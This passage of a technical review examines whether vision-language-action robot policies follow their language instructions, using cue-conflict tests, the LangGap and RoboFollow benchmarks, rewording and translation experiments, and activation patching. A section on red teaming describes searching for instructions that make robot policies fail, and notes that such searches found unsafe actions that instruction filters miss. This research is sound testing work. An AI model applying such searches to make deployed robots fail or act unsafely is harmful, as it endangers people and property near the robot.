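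On Object, OpenVLA-OFT did the scene's own task in 97–100% of episodes with a conflicting instruction, and the named task in at most 1%. Gibberish had no effect on it either. By contrast, π0.5 with a conflicting instruction did the named task in 28% of episodes, the scene's own task in 30% and neither in 42%.

π0.5's 67% language share on Object comes from a 66-point drop, from 98% to 32%. If the two experiments are comparable, π0.5 carried out the new instruction in well under half of the episodes lost in that drop, so the share probably overstates how often it follows instructions. In the other lost episodes, the conflict between the instruction and the scene seems to have left it unable to finish either task. With gibberish or no text, which doesn't contradict the scene, it still did the scene's own task 62–72% of the time.

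Results on Spatial fell in between: with unreadable instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 61–64% of episodes and π0.5 in 76–79%. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in nearly all episodes of some tasks and almost none of others, so it could recognize only some tasks from the layout.

OpenVLA-OFT normally uses a separate set of weights for each suite, which might explain why it seems to follow instructions on one suite and ignore them on another. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with a single OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites. It did the named task in 98% of episodes on Goal and 0% on Object, so one network can evidently follow instructions in some scenes and ignore them in others.

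This is strong evidence against the general claim that VLAs ignore language. It is closer to the truth to say that they use language where the scene leaves the task open, since a policy needs the words to succeed there. However, when the scene makes the task clear, policies vary in whether they ignore the words. OpenVLA-OFT ignored them on Object, π0.5 partly used them, and base OpenVLA almost never completed the original task when the words were wrong.

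A training experiment supports this qualification. The researchers painted a colored square in the corner of every image from the main camera, then fine-tuned base OpenVLA on the Goal tasks with the OFT method. Each of the ten tasks had its own color, so the image identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. If policies ignore the instruction whenever the image makes it redundant, this one should have learned to follow the squares.

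The policy did not learn to rely on the squares. When the square indicated one task and the sentence named another, it did the named task in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instructions were unreadable, it did the task indicated by the square only 7–8% of the time. The researchers argue that the pretrained model could already use the sentence well, so it gained nothing by learning the squares. This is plausible, but a small square is a much less natural cue than the arrangement of objects on a table, and the policy might have followed a more prominent visual cue instead of the sentence.

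### New tasks in familiar scenes

Following ten known instructions in one scene is still a limited ability, because a policy could treat each sentence as a label. *LangGap* (March 2026) tests whether a policy can follow new instructions in scenes it knows. It adds 59 tasks to the 40 in the original LIBERO benchmark, for a total of 99. The new tasks are all physically possible in LIBERO scenes, and each starts from the same scene as an original task, so a policy that repeats what it learned will fail.

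π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4% at the new ones. The researchers divided the new tasks by what had changed.

| Change to the task | Example | New tasks | π0.5 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to move | A ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 29.3% |
| Destination | The stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0.0% |
| Which of several identical objects | "The bowl to the right of the plate" | 5 | 11.0% |
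| Action | Open a drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7% |

The researchers conclude that π0.5 almost completely ignores the words for a destination. None of the 260 attempts with a changed destination succeeded, but the evidence that π0.5 handles changed destinations worse than changed objects is weaker. Twelve of the 13 destination tasks come from the Spatial suite, where the goal in training is always to put a bowl on a plate. Changing the object on Spatial also led to failure in nearly every case, with 3 successes in 160 attempts. The same change succeeded 33.8% of the time on Goal and 37.7% on Object. The suite may therefore explain much of the apparent difference between words for objects and words for places.

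A policy can also fail a new task for reasons other than language. One that has never picked up a ramekin might go to the right object but fumble it, and *LangGap* does not score that separately. This explanation is less convincing for the Object suite, because the training data includes picking up each of the suite's ten target items in some scene.

In the cue-conflict experiment, π0.5 followed 97% of the swapped training instructions in the Goal scene. Here, it succeeded in only 30% of attempts at nine new tasks in the same suite. π0.5 needed the instruction to choose between known tasks, but this did not give it a general ability to combine the words in new ways.

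Three other policies did worse on the new tasks: π0 scored 8.6%, SmolVLA 6.4% and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, 2.7%. But none of them scored above 50% on the original tasks, so their results are weaker evidence about language.

The researchers then tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning π0.5 on demonstrations of the new tasks, which they generated with a scripted controller.

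| Training tasks | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 new | The same task | 3.75% | 90.0% |
| 5 new, 1 original | The 5 new tasks | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| 5 new, 40 original | The 5 new tasks | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| 16 new | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 new, 40 original | The 16 new tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The success with one task shows that the policy can learn the movement, but not that it has learned any language, because a policy trained on one task can ignore its instruction. With five new tasks, success reached 28%, but it fell to 4% when the researchers mixed in all the original tasks, an effect they call dilution. Neither mixed policy improved much on the full set of 59 new tasks. They scored 22.8% and 20.4%, compared with 21.4% before the extra training, and their success on the original tasks fell to 89.5% and 85.5%.

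The evidence does not establish the researchers' conclusion that there is a fundamental limit on how well VLAs can learn varied instructions. Training stayed at 200,000 steps when they added the original tasks, so the share spent on the five new tasks fell from most of the training to roughly an eighth. The tests were also small, with 50 attempts in each of the five-task comparisons. The drop to 6.2% after training on the 16 new tasks suggests a problem with the training itself, because the policy had just practiced those same tasks. π0.5's scores on Goal show that it can learn ten tasks in one scene.

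### Scenes with many possible tasks

*RoboFollow* (September 2026) provides better evidence about what a policy learns when it needs the instruction throughout training. Its designers started from scene entropy, the measure behind the LIBERO figures of 0 and 3.3 bits. Written out in full for a task T and a starting scene S, it is

H(T | S) = −Σ_s p(s) Σ_t p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here p(s) is the fraction of demonstrations that start from scene s, and p(t | s) is the fraction of those that show task t. If every task has equally many demonstrations and K_s tasks share scene s, then each of those tasks has p(t | s) = 1/K_s, and the inner sum, with its minus sign, becomes log₂ K_s. Scene s has K_s of the K tasks, so p(s) = K_s/K. This gives the shorter formula used for LIBERO, the sum of (K_s / K) · log₂ K_s over the scenes.

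*RoboFollow* has 75 training tasks in six scene groups, four with 16 tasks each, one with 7 and one with 4. This gives

H = (4 × 16 × log₂ 16 + 7 × log₂ 7 + 4 × log₂ 4) / 75 ≈ (256 + 19.65 + 8) / 75 ≈ 3.782 bits

For LIBERO, the average over the four suites is (0 + 0 + 3.32 + 0.2) / 4 ≈ 0.880 bits. Scene entropy of 3.782 bits corresponds to about 14 equally likely tasks, and 0.880 bits to fewer than two. The LIBERO suites vary widely, however, and Goal, at 3.32 bits, comes close to *RoboFollow*.

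The tasks cover spatial relations such as "behind", object properties such as color and size, required routes and orientations, and simple logic such as "not A" or "first A, then B". The tests have four levels.

- **L0** repeats the conditions of training.
- **L1** keeps the instruction but swaps the positions of the objects.
- **L2** keeps the layout but recombines familiar words into a new instruction. If training included picking up a red block and pushing a blue one, for instance, L2 might include pushing the red one.
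- **L3** changes both the layout and the instruction.

Two scores help separate misunderstanding an instruction from failing to carry it out. The *intent score* measures whether the policy goes for the right object, route or action at each stage, even if it then drops something. The *execution score* measures whether it completes each stage. A fifth of the score depends on stopping when the task is done.

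The researchers fine-tuned nine policies on 3,750 demonstrations. π0.5 had the best average score. The table gives its average scores across the four areas and its intent score when it received no text.

| Level | Intent | Execution | Intent with empty text |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 92.1% | 90.4% | 14.9% |
| L1 | 56.0% | 52.8% | 8.0% |
| L2 | 38.5% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| L3 | 36.1% | 33.4% | 12.0% |

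At L0, removing the text cut π0.5's intent score from 92.1% to 14.9%, so the model clearly uses language here. It also learned dozens of tasks that share scenes, which makes the limit suggested by *LangGap* look more like a result of that particular training setup. But π0.5's scores fell sharply at the other levels. Its intent and execution scores stayed within about three points of each other, so it usually completed the steps it chose correctly and failed mainly by choosing the wrong ones.

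The fall at L2 is the clearest sign of a language problem, because the objects are where they were in training and only the combination of words is new. L1 is harder to interpret because many policies memorize where objects are. Zhou and colleagues found that moving an object far enough makes OpenVLA and π0 fail. In the spatial-relations tasks, π0's intent score fell from 98.2% at L0 to 0.0% at L1. The model may have tied each sentence to a fixed place on the table, in which case it used the words but failed to connect them with objects.

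OpenVLA-OFT follows nearly all the instructions in LIBERO-Goal, but in *RoboFollow* its intent score averaged only about 18% at L0. It had not learned the training tasks, so its low scores at the other levels are weak evidence about how well it generalizes.

### Remedies that failed

The researchers tried several remedies on the 16 object-property tasks, including a better vision-language model. The vision-language model inside the fine-tuned π0.5 correctly answered three of twenty questions about objects, colors and positions in the scene, while Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered 19. The researchers attached Qwen3-VL-4B to GR00T, a network that produces actions, to make a new policy called Qwen-GR00T.

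They also tried training Qwen-GR00T on picture questions alongside the robot demonstrations, so that it would not forget what it knew. LangForce, a method by other researchers, strengthens the statistical link between instructions and actions during training. *Classifier-free guidance* exaggerates the effect of the instruction while the robot is running. At each refinement of the motion, the policy computes one direction of change with the instruction, v_ℓ, and one without it, v_∅, then uses

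v = v_∅ + w · (v_ℓ − v_∅)

where w = 1 is the ordinary policy and a larger w gives the words more influence.

| Policy | Intent, L0 | Intent, L1 | Intent, L2 | Intent, L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| π0.5, guidance w = 1.2 | 55.9% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| π0.5, guidance w = 1.5 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 28.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen-GR00T | 67.9% | 6.3% | 31.1% | 14.8% |
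| Qwen-GR00T, general picture questions | 60.1% | 3.5% | 26.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen-GR00T, questions about these scenes | 68.2% | 0.0% | 21.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-GR00T, both kinds of question | 66.6% | 2.9% | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| LangForce | 65.1% | 6.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

None of these policies matched ordinary π0.5 at any level, and guidance made results worse even at L0. The researchers think this is because a policy without an instruction can only guess the task in these scenes, so v_∅ is mostly noise and exaggerating the difference from it makes the motion erratic. Where the scene makes the task obvious, v_∅ would already be a sensible movement.

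The Qwen-GR00T result is limited evidence about vision-language models, because this policy also differs from π0.5 in other ways and learned the training tasks much less well. Comparisons among the Qwen-GR00T versions are fairer, because only the added questions differ. Those questions gave no consistent benefit, even when they were about the scenes used in the test. Apparently, a model can answer questions about a scene without its action network using that knowledge.

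More data helped π0.5 a little. Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised its intent score at every level, but the gap between L0 and L2 stayed at about 55 points. Using five wordings for each task instead of one raised L3 from 41.5% to 53.0% but left L2 at about 32%. The researchers did not train on more varied layouts, which would be the most direct way to stop a policy from associating an instruction with a fixed place on the table.

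## One-word changes, searched wordings and translations

An average over paraphrases can hide large differences between individual wordings. On LIBERO-Para, π0.5 keeps about 73% of its successes. That could mean every wording fails somewhat more often than the original, or that most wordings work perfectly and the rest never work. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, looked for single words that change whether the robot succeeds.

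### Pairs that differ by one edit

They tested two policies in simulation. The first was a π0 fine-tuned on Bridge, a collection of demonstrations on a small arm called WidowX, and tested on tasks from SIMPLER, which recreates real robot test scenes in simulation. Its training had included rewordings of each task, so one would expect it to be less sensitive to rewording than most policies. The second was a π0.5 fine-tuned on the four usual LIBERO suites.

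1. A language model looked through earlier results for many rewordings and proposed sets of instructions that differ by one edit, such as a new noun or an added color.
2. The researchers ran each instruction from the same starting layouts, with 72 attempts per instruction for π0 and 50 for π0.5.
3. They kept a set if the gap between its best and worst wordings was significant at the 5% level. For π0.5, the gap also had to be at least 18 points.
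4. They removed sets by hand if the losing wording could have referred to more than one object in the scene.

This left 26 sets for π0 and 15 for π0.5.

| Policy | Better wording | Worse wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" (100%) | "switch on the hot plate" (2%) | 98 points |
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" (100%) | "turn on the stove" (6%) | 94 points |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" (69%) | The same without "purple" (8%) | 61 points |
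| π0.5 | "plate" | "dish" | 56 points |
| Probably π0 | "pepsi" | "Pepsi" | 44 points |
| π0 | "plate" | "dish" | 19 points |

The 6% for "turn on the stove" is surprisingly low for one of LIBERO-Goal's ten training instructions, but it was almost certainly measured in a different scene. If π0.5 succeeded only 6% of the time on that instruction in the Goal scene, its average over the suite could be at most (9 × 100 + 6) / 10 = 90.6%, but Kim and colleagues measured 97.6%. A likely source is LIBERO-90, a set of 90 other tasks that this π0.5 had not trained on. Perhaps the familiar sentence triggered a movement that works in the Goal scene but misses the stove elsewhere, while "fire up" did not. If so, the training wording is not always the most reliable choice in a new scene.

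The failures with "hot plate" and "dish" may also be due partly to confusion with other objects, not just to failure to recognize a synonym. The Goal scene contains both a plate and a stove, so if the test took place there, "hot plate" includes the name of the wrong object. That could mislead a policy that matches keywords, though it would not mislead a person. Kim and colleagues excluded "dish" from LIBERO-Para because it could mean a bowl. Watts and Cui used it, so ambiguity may account for some of π0.5's 56-point loss if there was a bowl on the table.

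Even the capital letter in "Pepsi" can matter, because the robot's software turns "Pepsi" and "pepsi" into different tokens. When someone speaks to a robot, the transcription software, not the speaker, determines the capitalization.

Watts and Cui did not correct for multiple comparisons. They tested 426 pairs for π0.5, so about 0.05 × 426 ≈ 21 would reach significance by chance. The largest gaps would survive a strict correction, which requires p < 0.05 / 426 ≈ 0.0001. With 50 attempts per wording, the gap needed is at most about 39 points. The losses from "hot plate" and "dish" pass that test for π0.5, but a 20-point loss from changing "bowl" to "black bowl" does not. The manual check removed eight of the 23 significant sets for π0.5.

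Significant gaps appeared in 44% of the pairs for tasks that π0.5 had trained on, but in only 5% of the pairs for other tasks, about the rate expected by chance. Watts and Cui suggest that π0.5 relies on memorized phrasings for the familiar tasks and can fail when a single word changes.

Across tasks, specific everyday names usually worked better than general ones, with "pepsi" beating "soda" by 39 points. The effect of adding a color was less predictable. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's score by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another, so a user could not learn a simple rule about when to mention the color. These pairs are the most extreme results of a deliberate search, so they show how much one word can matter but give little evidence of how often it does.

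### Searching for the best wording

Watts and Cui also asked how well a policy could do if it were always given the right wording. For each task, a vision-language model wrote 16 rewordings, the researchers scored each one in simulation, and the model used the scores to write 16 more. After three rounds, they took the best of the 48 rewordings.

Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates it. Each of π0's wordings had 36 attempts, so if all 48 had a true success rate of 30%, each score would have a standard error of

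√(0.3 × 0.7 / 36) ≈ 7.6 points

and the best of them would typically show about 47% by luck alone. The researchers therefore tested each winner again, with 288 new attempts. Six of the 24 layouts had played no part in the selection, and the improvement was the same on those.

They divided π0's twelve test tasks into five whose benchmark instructions use only nouns that occur in the Bridge training instructions, and seven whose instructions include at least one noun that does not. With the benchmark's wording, π0 did 21 points better on the tasks with familiar nouns. With the best wording found for each task, the difference was 3 points.

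The *headroom* of a task is its success rate with the best wording minus its success rate with the benchmark's wording. The two gaps are related by

gap with benchmark wording = gap with best wording + (headroom on unfamiliar tasks − headroom on familiar tasks)

or 21 = 3 + 18. Better wording therefore helped the unfamiliar tasks by 18 points more. The arm could evidently carry out those tasks almost as well as the familiar ones, and most of what looked like a failure to generalize was a failure to respond to particular sentences.

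That conclusion depends on the definition of an unfamiliar task. Here, a task counts as unfamiliar because of a noun in its instruction, so changing the instruction naturally helps. There were also only twelve tasks. The results for π0.5 are different on LIBERO, where the unfamiliar tasks come from LIBERO-90.

| Tasks | Benchmark wording | Convoluted wording | Best wording found |
|---|---|---|---|
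| 10 included in fine-tuning | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| 18 not included | 52% | 48% | 66% |
| Gap | 45 points | −1 point | 33 points |

Here, the best wording removes only 12 of the 45 points. Awkward phrasing explains only part of the difficulty when a policy was never trained on a task in a given scene.

Both results are a problem for benchmarks that use one wording per task, as LIBERO and SIMPLER do. On a task from training, the benchmark's sentence is close to the best possible wording, so the score is a poor guide to how the arm performs when someone phrases the request differently. On a new task, the arm may be capable of much more than it does with the designer's sentence. A benchmark that compares trained and new tasks will therefore tend to exaggerate the difference in performance.

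### Searching for wordings that fail

The opposite search is older. *Red teaming* means deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail, and Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, applied it to robot instructions. Their method looks for a set of instructions ℓ₁ to ℓ_N that minimizes

Σᵢ R(π, ℓᵢ) − Div(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N)

where R is the policy's success with an instruction and Div measures how varied the set is. Without the second term, the search could return the same failing sentence many times with small changes.

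GPT-4o received a picture of the scene and a short task name such as "open_drawer", and wrote a list of instructions that a user might give. It did this five times, and the researchers kept the most varied list. They ran those instructions on the robot and put the ones it failed to carry out into the next prompt as examples to imitate.

The main target was 3D-Diffuser, a policy that generates movements by diffusion and reads instructions through a pretrained text encoder. Its success on CALVIN fell from 90% with the training instructions to 53% with the searched ones. Success fell to 66.9% when GPT-4o just reworded the training instructions, so ordinary rewording accounts for more than half of the loss. On RLBench, another simulated benchmark, success fell from 79% to 3% with instructions generated without feedback from failures. Karnik and colleagues think this is because RLBench builds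 its training instructions from templates, whereas people wrote CALVIN's.

They also tested OpenVLA on picking up a Coke can in SIMPLER. It succeeded 76% of the time with the benchmark's instruction and 30.8% with generated ones, again without feedback.

Some of the generated instructions do not describe the task properly. One for pushing a block into a drawer reads "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully", and a robot that obeyed it would fail the success test. Karnik and colleagues list seven instructions that OpenVLA failed to follow with the can, and three of them leave out lifting it, such as "carefully reach for the middle of the red can". The other four are clear, such as "Move towards the table and use your arm to pick up the red can". The sensitivity is therefore real, but 30.8% probably makes it look worse than it is.

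This problem gets worse as the search gets better. Changing the task is an easy way to make a robot fail, so a search that rewards failure will favor instructions that change the task unless something else rules them out. Random paraphrases have no such bias. Karnik and colleagues relied on the prompt to keep the instructions faithful to the original task, which is a weak safeguard.

Their search also turned up unsafe behavior. 3D-Diffuser knocked things off the table when told to rotate an object ten degrees and keep it in place. The researchers point out that a filter for dangerous instructions would not catch this, because the instruction is harmless. They describe only a few such episodes, so there is no estimate of how common this behavior is.

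Later searches are more elaborate. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looks for many different kinds of instruction that cause failures, then uses them as training data. *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming* (Tong, He and colleagues, 2026) trains the instruction generator by reinforcement learning, with a reward for variety. *SABER* limits how much of the instruction the attacker may change, which makes it easier to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

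### Translated instructions

Translating an instruction keeps its goal but replaces nearly every word. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, used Google Translate to put LIBERO's instructions into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French, Spanish, Arabic, Thai, Portuguese and Vietnamese, then tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 without further training. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the nine languages and, for comparison, the rates with gibberish or empty text from the cue-conflict experiment where available.

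| Policy | Suite | English | Nine other languages | Gibberish or empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 97.6% | 49.2–64.0% | 61–64% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.4% | 73.2–97.8% | No loss with gibberish |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 97.9% | 6.4–15.2% | 10–13% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 94.5% | 65.0–84.4% | – |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 97.8% | 67.8–75.4% | 76–79% |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.8% | 67.8–80.8% | 62–72% |
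| π0.5 | Goal | 97.6% | 11.4–16.8% | 7–12% |
| π0.5 | Long | 93.4% | 70.8–77.6% | – |

On Goal, where the scene does not reveal the task, translation lowered both policies' scores by more than 80 points in every language, to about what they score with gibberish. The policies seem to have gotten almost no information from the translated words and to have performed a default task that was occasionally the right one.

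Dong and colleagues summarize the damage as a drop of 30–50% in average success, but that average depends mainly on which suites one includes.

OpenVLA-OFT's results on Object are harder to explain. It does not need the instruction there, since giving it another task's instruction lowers its score by only 1.6 points. Spanish and French translations lowered the score by less than a point, as one would expect, but Chinese lowered it by 22.4 points and Arabic by 25.2, far more than the wrong instruction did. So text that a policy does not need can still disturb its movements, perhaps when the characters are unlike anything in its fine-tuning data. Unfamiliar characters cannot be the full explanation, though, since Japanese lowered the score by only 6.4 points.

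To check the translations, the researchers translated them back into English with Google Translate and compared the policies' predictions with those for the original instructions. The predictions agreed 98–99% of the time. This check is fairly easy to pass, because a policy that works from the scene will predict much the same thing whatever the instruction. Still, bad translations would have to be extremely common to explain the results on Goal.

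The failures look like misunderstandings. Dong and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and recorded the first step that went irrecoverably wrong in each. This was the movement toward the target in 53 attempts and the grasp in 18.

### Extra words that change nothing

*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* describes a milder manipulation, which keeps the whole instruction and adds adverbs after it that name no object, direction or action. An instruction might become "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket instead presumably". Two such adverbs were enough to ruin SmolVLA's performance on Goal. The same happened on Object, whose results are shown here for five of the eight policies tested.

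| Extra words | SmolVLA | SmolVLA-LP | π0 | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 87.4% | 65.4% | 83.2% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 37.2% | 11.4% | 60.6% | 82.6% | 99.2% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% | 81.0% | 99.4% |
| 32 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 59.6% | 66.8% | 99.2% |

SmolVLA-LP is SmolVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus data. The three policies missing from the table always lost less than one point. With two words drawn at random from a list that included "giraffe" and "volcano", SmolVLA lost an average of 36.3 points and SmolVLA-LP lost 69.1, so the particular adverbs do not explain the result. Even the longest instructions fit within SmolVLA's length limit, so the software did not cut any of them off.

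People sometimes add irrelevant words to instructions, and so does software. LIBERO-Plus attaches settings such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381" to 84.7% of its instructions, and the policy receives them as part of the command. Removing this text raised SmolVLA's success rate by 17.7 to 40.8 points, depending on the suite, and SmolVLA-LP's by 28.4 to 51.7. No other policy changed by more than 8.2 points. On the Object variants, π0 led SmolVLA-LP by 36.5 points with the settings attached and trailed it by 12.4 without them. For SmolVLA and SmolVLA-LP, the tests of new camera angles were therefore partly measuring the effect of the added text. LIBERO-Plus's reworded instructions contain no settings, so its language scores are unaffected.

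### Best case, worst case and average

Let S(ℓ) be a policy's success rate on a task with wording ℓ, and q(ℓ) the probability that a user would choose that wording. Three summaries are then

average = Σ q(ℓ) · S(ℓ)

best case = max S(ℓ)

worst case = min S(ℓ)

with the maximum and minimum taken over all wordings that ask for the same goal. A benchmark that uses one wording reports a single S(ℓ), which need not be close to any of the three.

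The best case estimates what the robot can do when language is not the obstacle. Developers can use it to tell whether a failure calls for more practice with the movement or better handling of words. It also sets an upper limit on how much they could gain by rewriting a user's instruction before the policy receives it. Watts and Cui went on to try this kind of rewriting. The best case is a poor guide to a user's experience, because nobody knows the best wording in advance.

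The worst case matters when one failure can do serious harm. No search can establish it, since a longer search might always find a wording that scores lower. The true worst case is therefore at least as bad as the lowest score found, provided that the instruction is valid and the score is not due to chance. Likewise, the true best case is at least as good as the highest score found. Both scores depend on how thorough the search was, so comparing two policies requires equally thorough searches.

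The average is the most relevant of the three for most users, but estimating it requires knowing how people talk to robots, which the paraphrase sets written by language models don't show. Watts and Cui came closer by showing acquaintances aged 11 to 85 videos of π0's twelve tasks and asking how they would request each one from a child, an adult and a robot. The participants, who never saw the benchmark's wording, gave 392 requests.

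π0 succeeded 23.0% of the time with these requests, compared with 36.1% with the benchmark's instructions. It managed 24.5% with deliberately convoluted instructions, so people's ordinary language was at least as hard for it as wording designed to be difficult. For π0.5 on familiar LIBERO tasks, natural-sounding requests written by a language model succeeded 93.6% of the time, so the benchmark's 97% is a decent guide there, at least if people's own requests are no harder.

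Even a well-measured average success rate doesn't show whether a robot fails occasionally with every wording or always with some. Two robots could both average 70%, one by succeeding 70% of the time with every wording, the other by always succeeding with 70% of wordings and never with the rest. With the first robot, someone who repeats a failed command will fail three times in a row only about 3% of the time (0.3³). With the second, 30% of people will fail however often they repeat themselves, and will have to reword the command. Reporting the share of wordings that almost always fail would distinguish the two robots, and it requires only several attempts per wording, which many of these experiments already include.

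## Measurements inside the models

When a policy fails on a reworded instruction, it may no longer represent the right task internally, or it may represent the task but not turn it into the right movements. The policy needs better handling of language in the first case and a better link from language to movement in the second. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, argue that policies mostly still represent the right task, based on measurements of VLA-Adapter, SmolVLA and π0.5.

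### Which task the movement resembles

The first measure uses the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, which share one scene. A policy predicts a movement from a camera image and a paraphrased instruction, then predicts one from the same image for each of the ten training instructions. The paraphrase "switch the stove on" counts as a hit if its predicted movement is closer to the one for "turn on the stove" than to the other nine. A policy whose predicted movements for paraphrases were unrelated to the task would score about 0.1, the level expected by chance.

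VLA-Adapter predicts eight steps of seven numbers each, so a prediction a is a list of 56 numbers. Yin and Zhang subtract an average movement μ, scale the result to length 1, and measure the distance D between two predictions:

ā = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

D(a, b) = ‖ā − b̄‖

The measurements used the first frame from each of 100 attempts and ten handwritten paraphrases, one per task. Pairing every frame with every paraphrase gives 1,000 comparisons, but all of them rely on those ten paraphrases. The last column of the table below gives success rates from a separate test, which apparently used the same paraphrases.

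| Policy | Closest to the right task | Effect of a wrong instruction relative to a paraphrase | Success with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 0.675 | 2.8 times as large | 56% |
| SmolVLA | 0.516 | 1.9 times as large | 7% |
| π0.5 | 0.941 | 4.1 times as large | 90% |

All three policies score far above chance, so paraphrasing does not erase the task in general. But these are averages over successes and failures, and the question concerns the failures. If r is the retrieval score and s the success rate, the share of failures that began with a movement closest to the right task is at least

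(r − s) / (1 − s)

If the two tests are comparable, this gives 26% for VLA-Adapter, 48% for SmolVLA and 41% for π0.5. SmolVLA therefore seems to have started many failed attempts roughly correctly. Up to three quarters of VLA-Adapter's failures could have begun with a movement that looked more like another task.

Tasks are also hard to tell apart at the first frame. Four of the ten tasks involve picking up the bowl and putting it somewhere, and three of those begin by reaching for it. A policy could confuse the destinations of these three tasks without its first movement changing much.

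### Changing VLA-Adapter's language features

VLA-Adapter is convenient for experiments because it has two fairly separate parts. A vision-language model, Qwen, processes the instruction together with the image, and a 24-block action module turns the resulting features into movement. Yin and Zhang changed those features in three ways while the robot carried out paraphrased instructions.

They first swapped in the features of the training instruction. This technique is called *activation patching*. They ran the policy with both wordings from identical conditions, then replaced the features entering the last block of the paraphrase run with those from the training-instruction run. They measured how much of the difference in predicted movement this removed:

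recovery = 1 − d(patched, training) / d(paraphrase, training)

Here, d is the average distance between predictions. Recovery was 96.8%, and success rose from 60% to 96%. Features from a different task instead moved the prediction toward that task.

Their second experiment tested whether the image was disturbing the language features. According to 新浪科技's *反击VLA中「L」无用论* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, the network ran once with the real image and once with a fixed one. The action module took its language features from the fixed-image run and received the real view of the scene separately. When the fixed image was a dummy, success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6%, a gain of 14.8 points. When it was a natural image, the gain was 7.2 points.

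In the third experiment, Yin and Zhang looked for directions in the feature space that consistently separate paraphrases from training instructions. They estimated 32 such directions from eight tasks and removed them from the features of the other two, repeating this until every task had been held out. If v₁ to v₃₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1, removing them from features z leaves

z′ = z − Σᵢ (z · vᵢ) vᵢ

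The average relative difference between the movements predicted for a paraphrase and for its training instruction fell from 0.436 to 0.228. Removing 32 random directions left it at 0.439.

| Change | Success before | Success after | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training instruction's features swapped in | 60% | 96% | Not reported |
| Fixed image in the language branch | 46.8% | 61.6% | 4,092 |
| 32 wording directions removed | 55% | 90% | 20 |

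In the last row, successes rose from 11 to 18. Even if the change fixed seven failures and caused no new ones, an exact paired test would give p ≈ 0.016, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Yin and Zhang report the comparison with random directions only for predicted movements, not for success.

### What a successful swap shows

Yin and Zhang conclude from the swap that Qwen preserves the task information and that the action module mishandles it. The swap alone doesn't establish this, because it replaces the paraphrase's features with the training instruction's. It shows that the training instruction's features, once swapped in, are enough to produce the right movement, but that could be true even if the paraphrase's features contained nothing about the task.

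*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two tests. Copying features from a run that works into one that fails tests whether those features are sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying features from the failing run into the working one tests whether the features they replace are necessary to maintain it, and neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a feature from a late layer already reflects everything the earlier layers computed in the working run, so a late swap can repair a fault that arose much earlier.

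In other policies, swapping in features from the true instruction can largely restore performance even when the prompt contains no information about the task. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested this by replacing instructions with function words that said nothing about the task. With this filler, π0.5 completed the chosen LIBERO-Goal task in 12 of 150 attempts. It succeeded in 137 when the true instruction's average features replaced those at the instruction positions, and in 139 with the true instruction itself. On Object tasks, the swap raised SmolVLA's successes from 0 of 50 to 44 of 50. It worked about as well in these tests as it did for paraphrases in VLA-Adapter.

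Removing the wording directions provides better evidence for Yin and Zhang's conclusion. The directions came from other tasks, so subtracting them could not add information about which held-out task to do. The information that let the action module succeed afterward must already have been in the paraphrase's features. The test also used new prompts and control interventions, two of the safeguards that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends for patching experiments. A larger test that reproduced the rise in success would be strong evidence that VLA-Adapter often retains the task information but responds badly to irrelevant changes in its features.

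The fixed-image result is less direct. The fixed image also adds no information about the task, but Qwen has to process the paraphrase again with it, so Qwen could have lost information about the task with the real image and kept it with the fixed one. The improvement does show that the image interferes with VLA-Adapter's use of language, though it closes only 14.8 points of the 51.4-point gap in success rate between training instructions and paraphrases.

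A *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's features, would test more directly whether those features contain the task. Even a perfect probe would not show whether the policy uses that information. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a probe establishes an association, and that a claim about control requires changing the features and observing the effect. Grant and colleagues found that a probe could identify the kind of prompt, such as a correct or an empty one, with over 99% accuracy in every VLA they tested, yet some of those policies still completed many tasks without any instruction.

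### A new text encoder and a retrained action module

Yin and Zhang then used their diagnosis to redesign the policies. Their method, Grounded Semantic Re-binding (GSR), works on VLA-Adapter as follows.

1. T5, a language model pretrained on text, encodes the real instruction without receiving the image. Its weights stay frozen.
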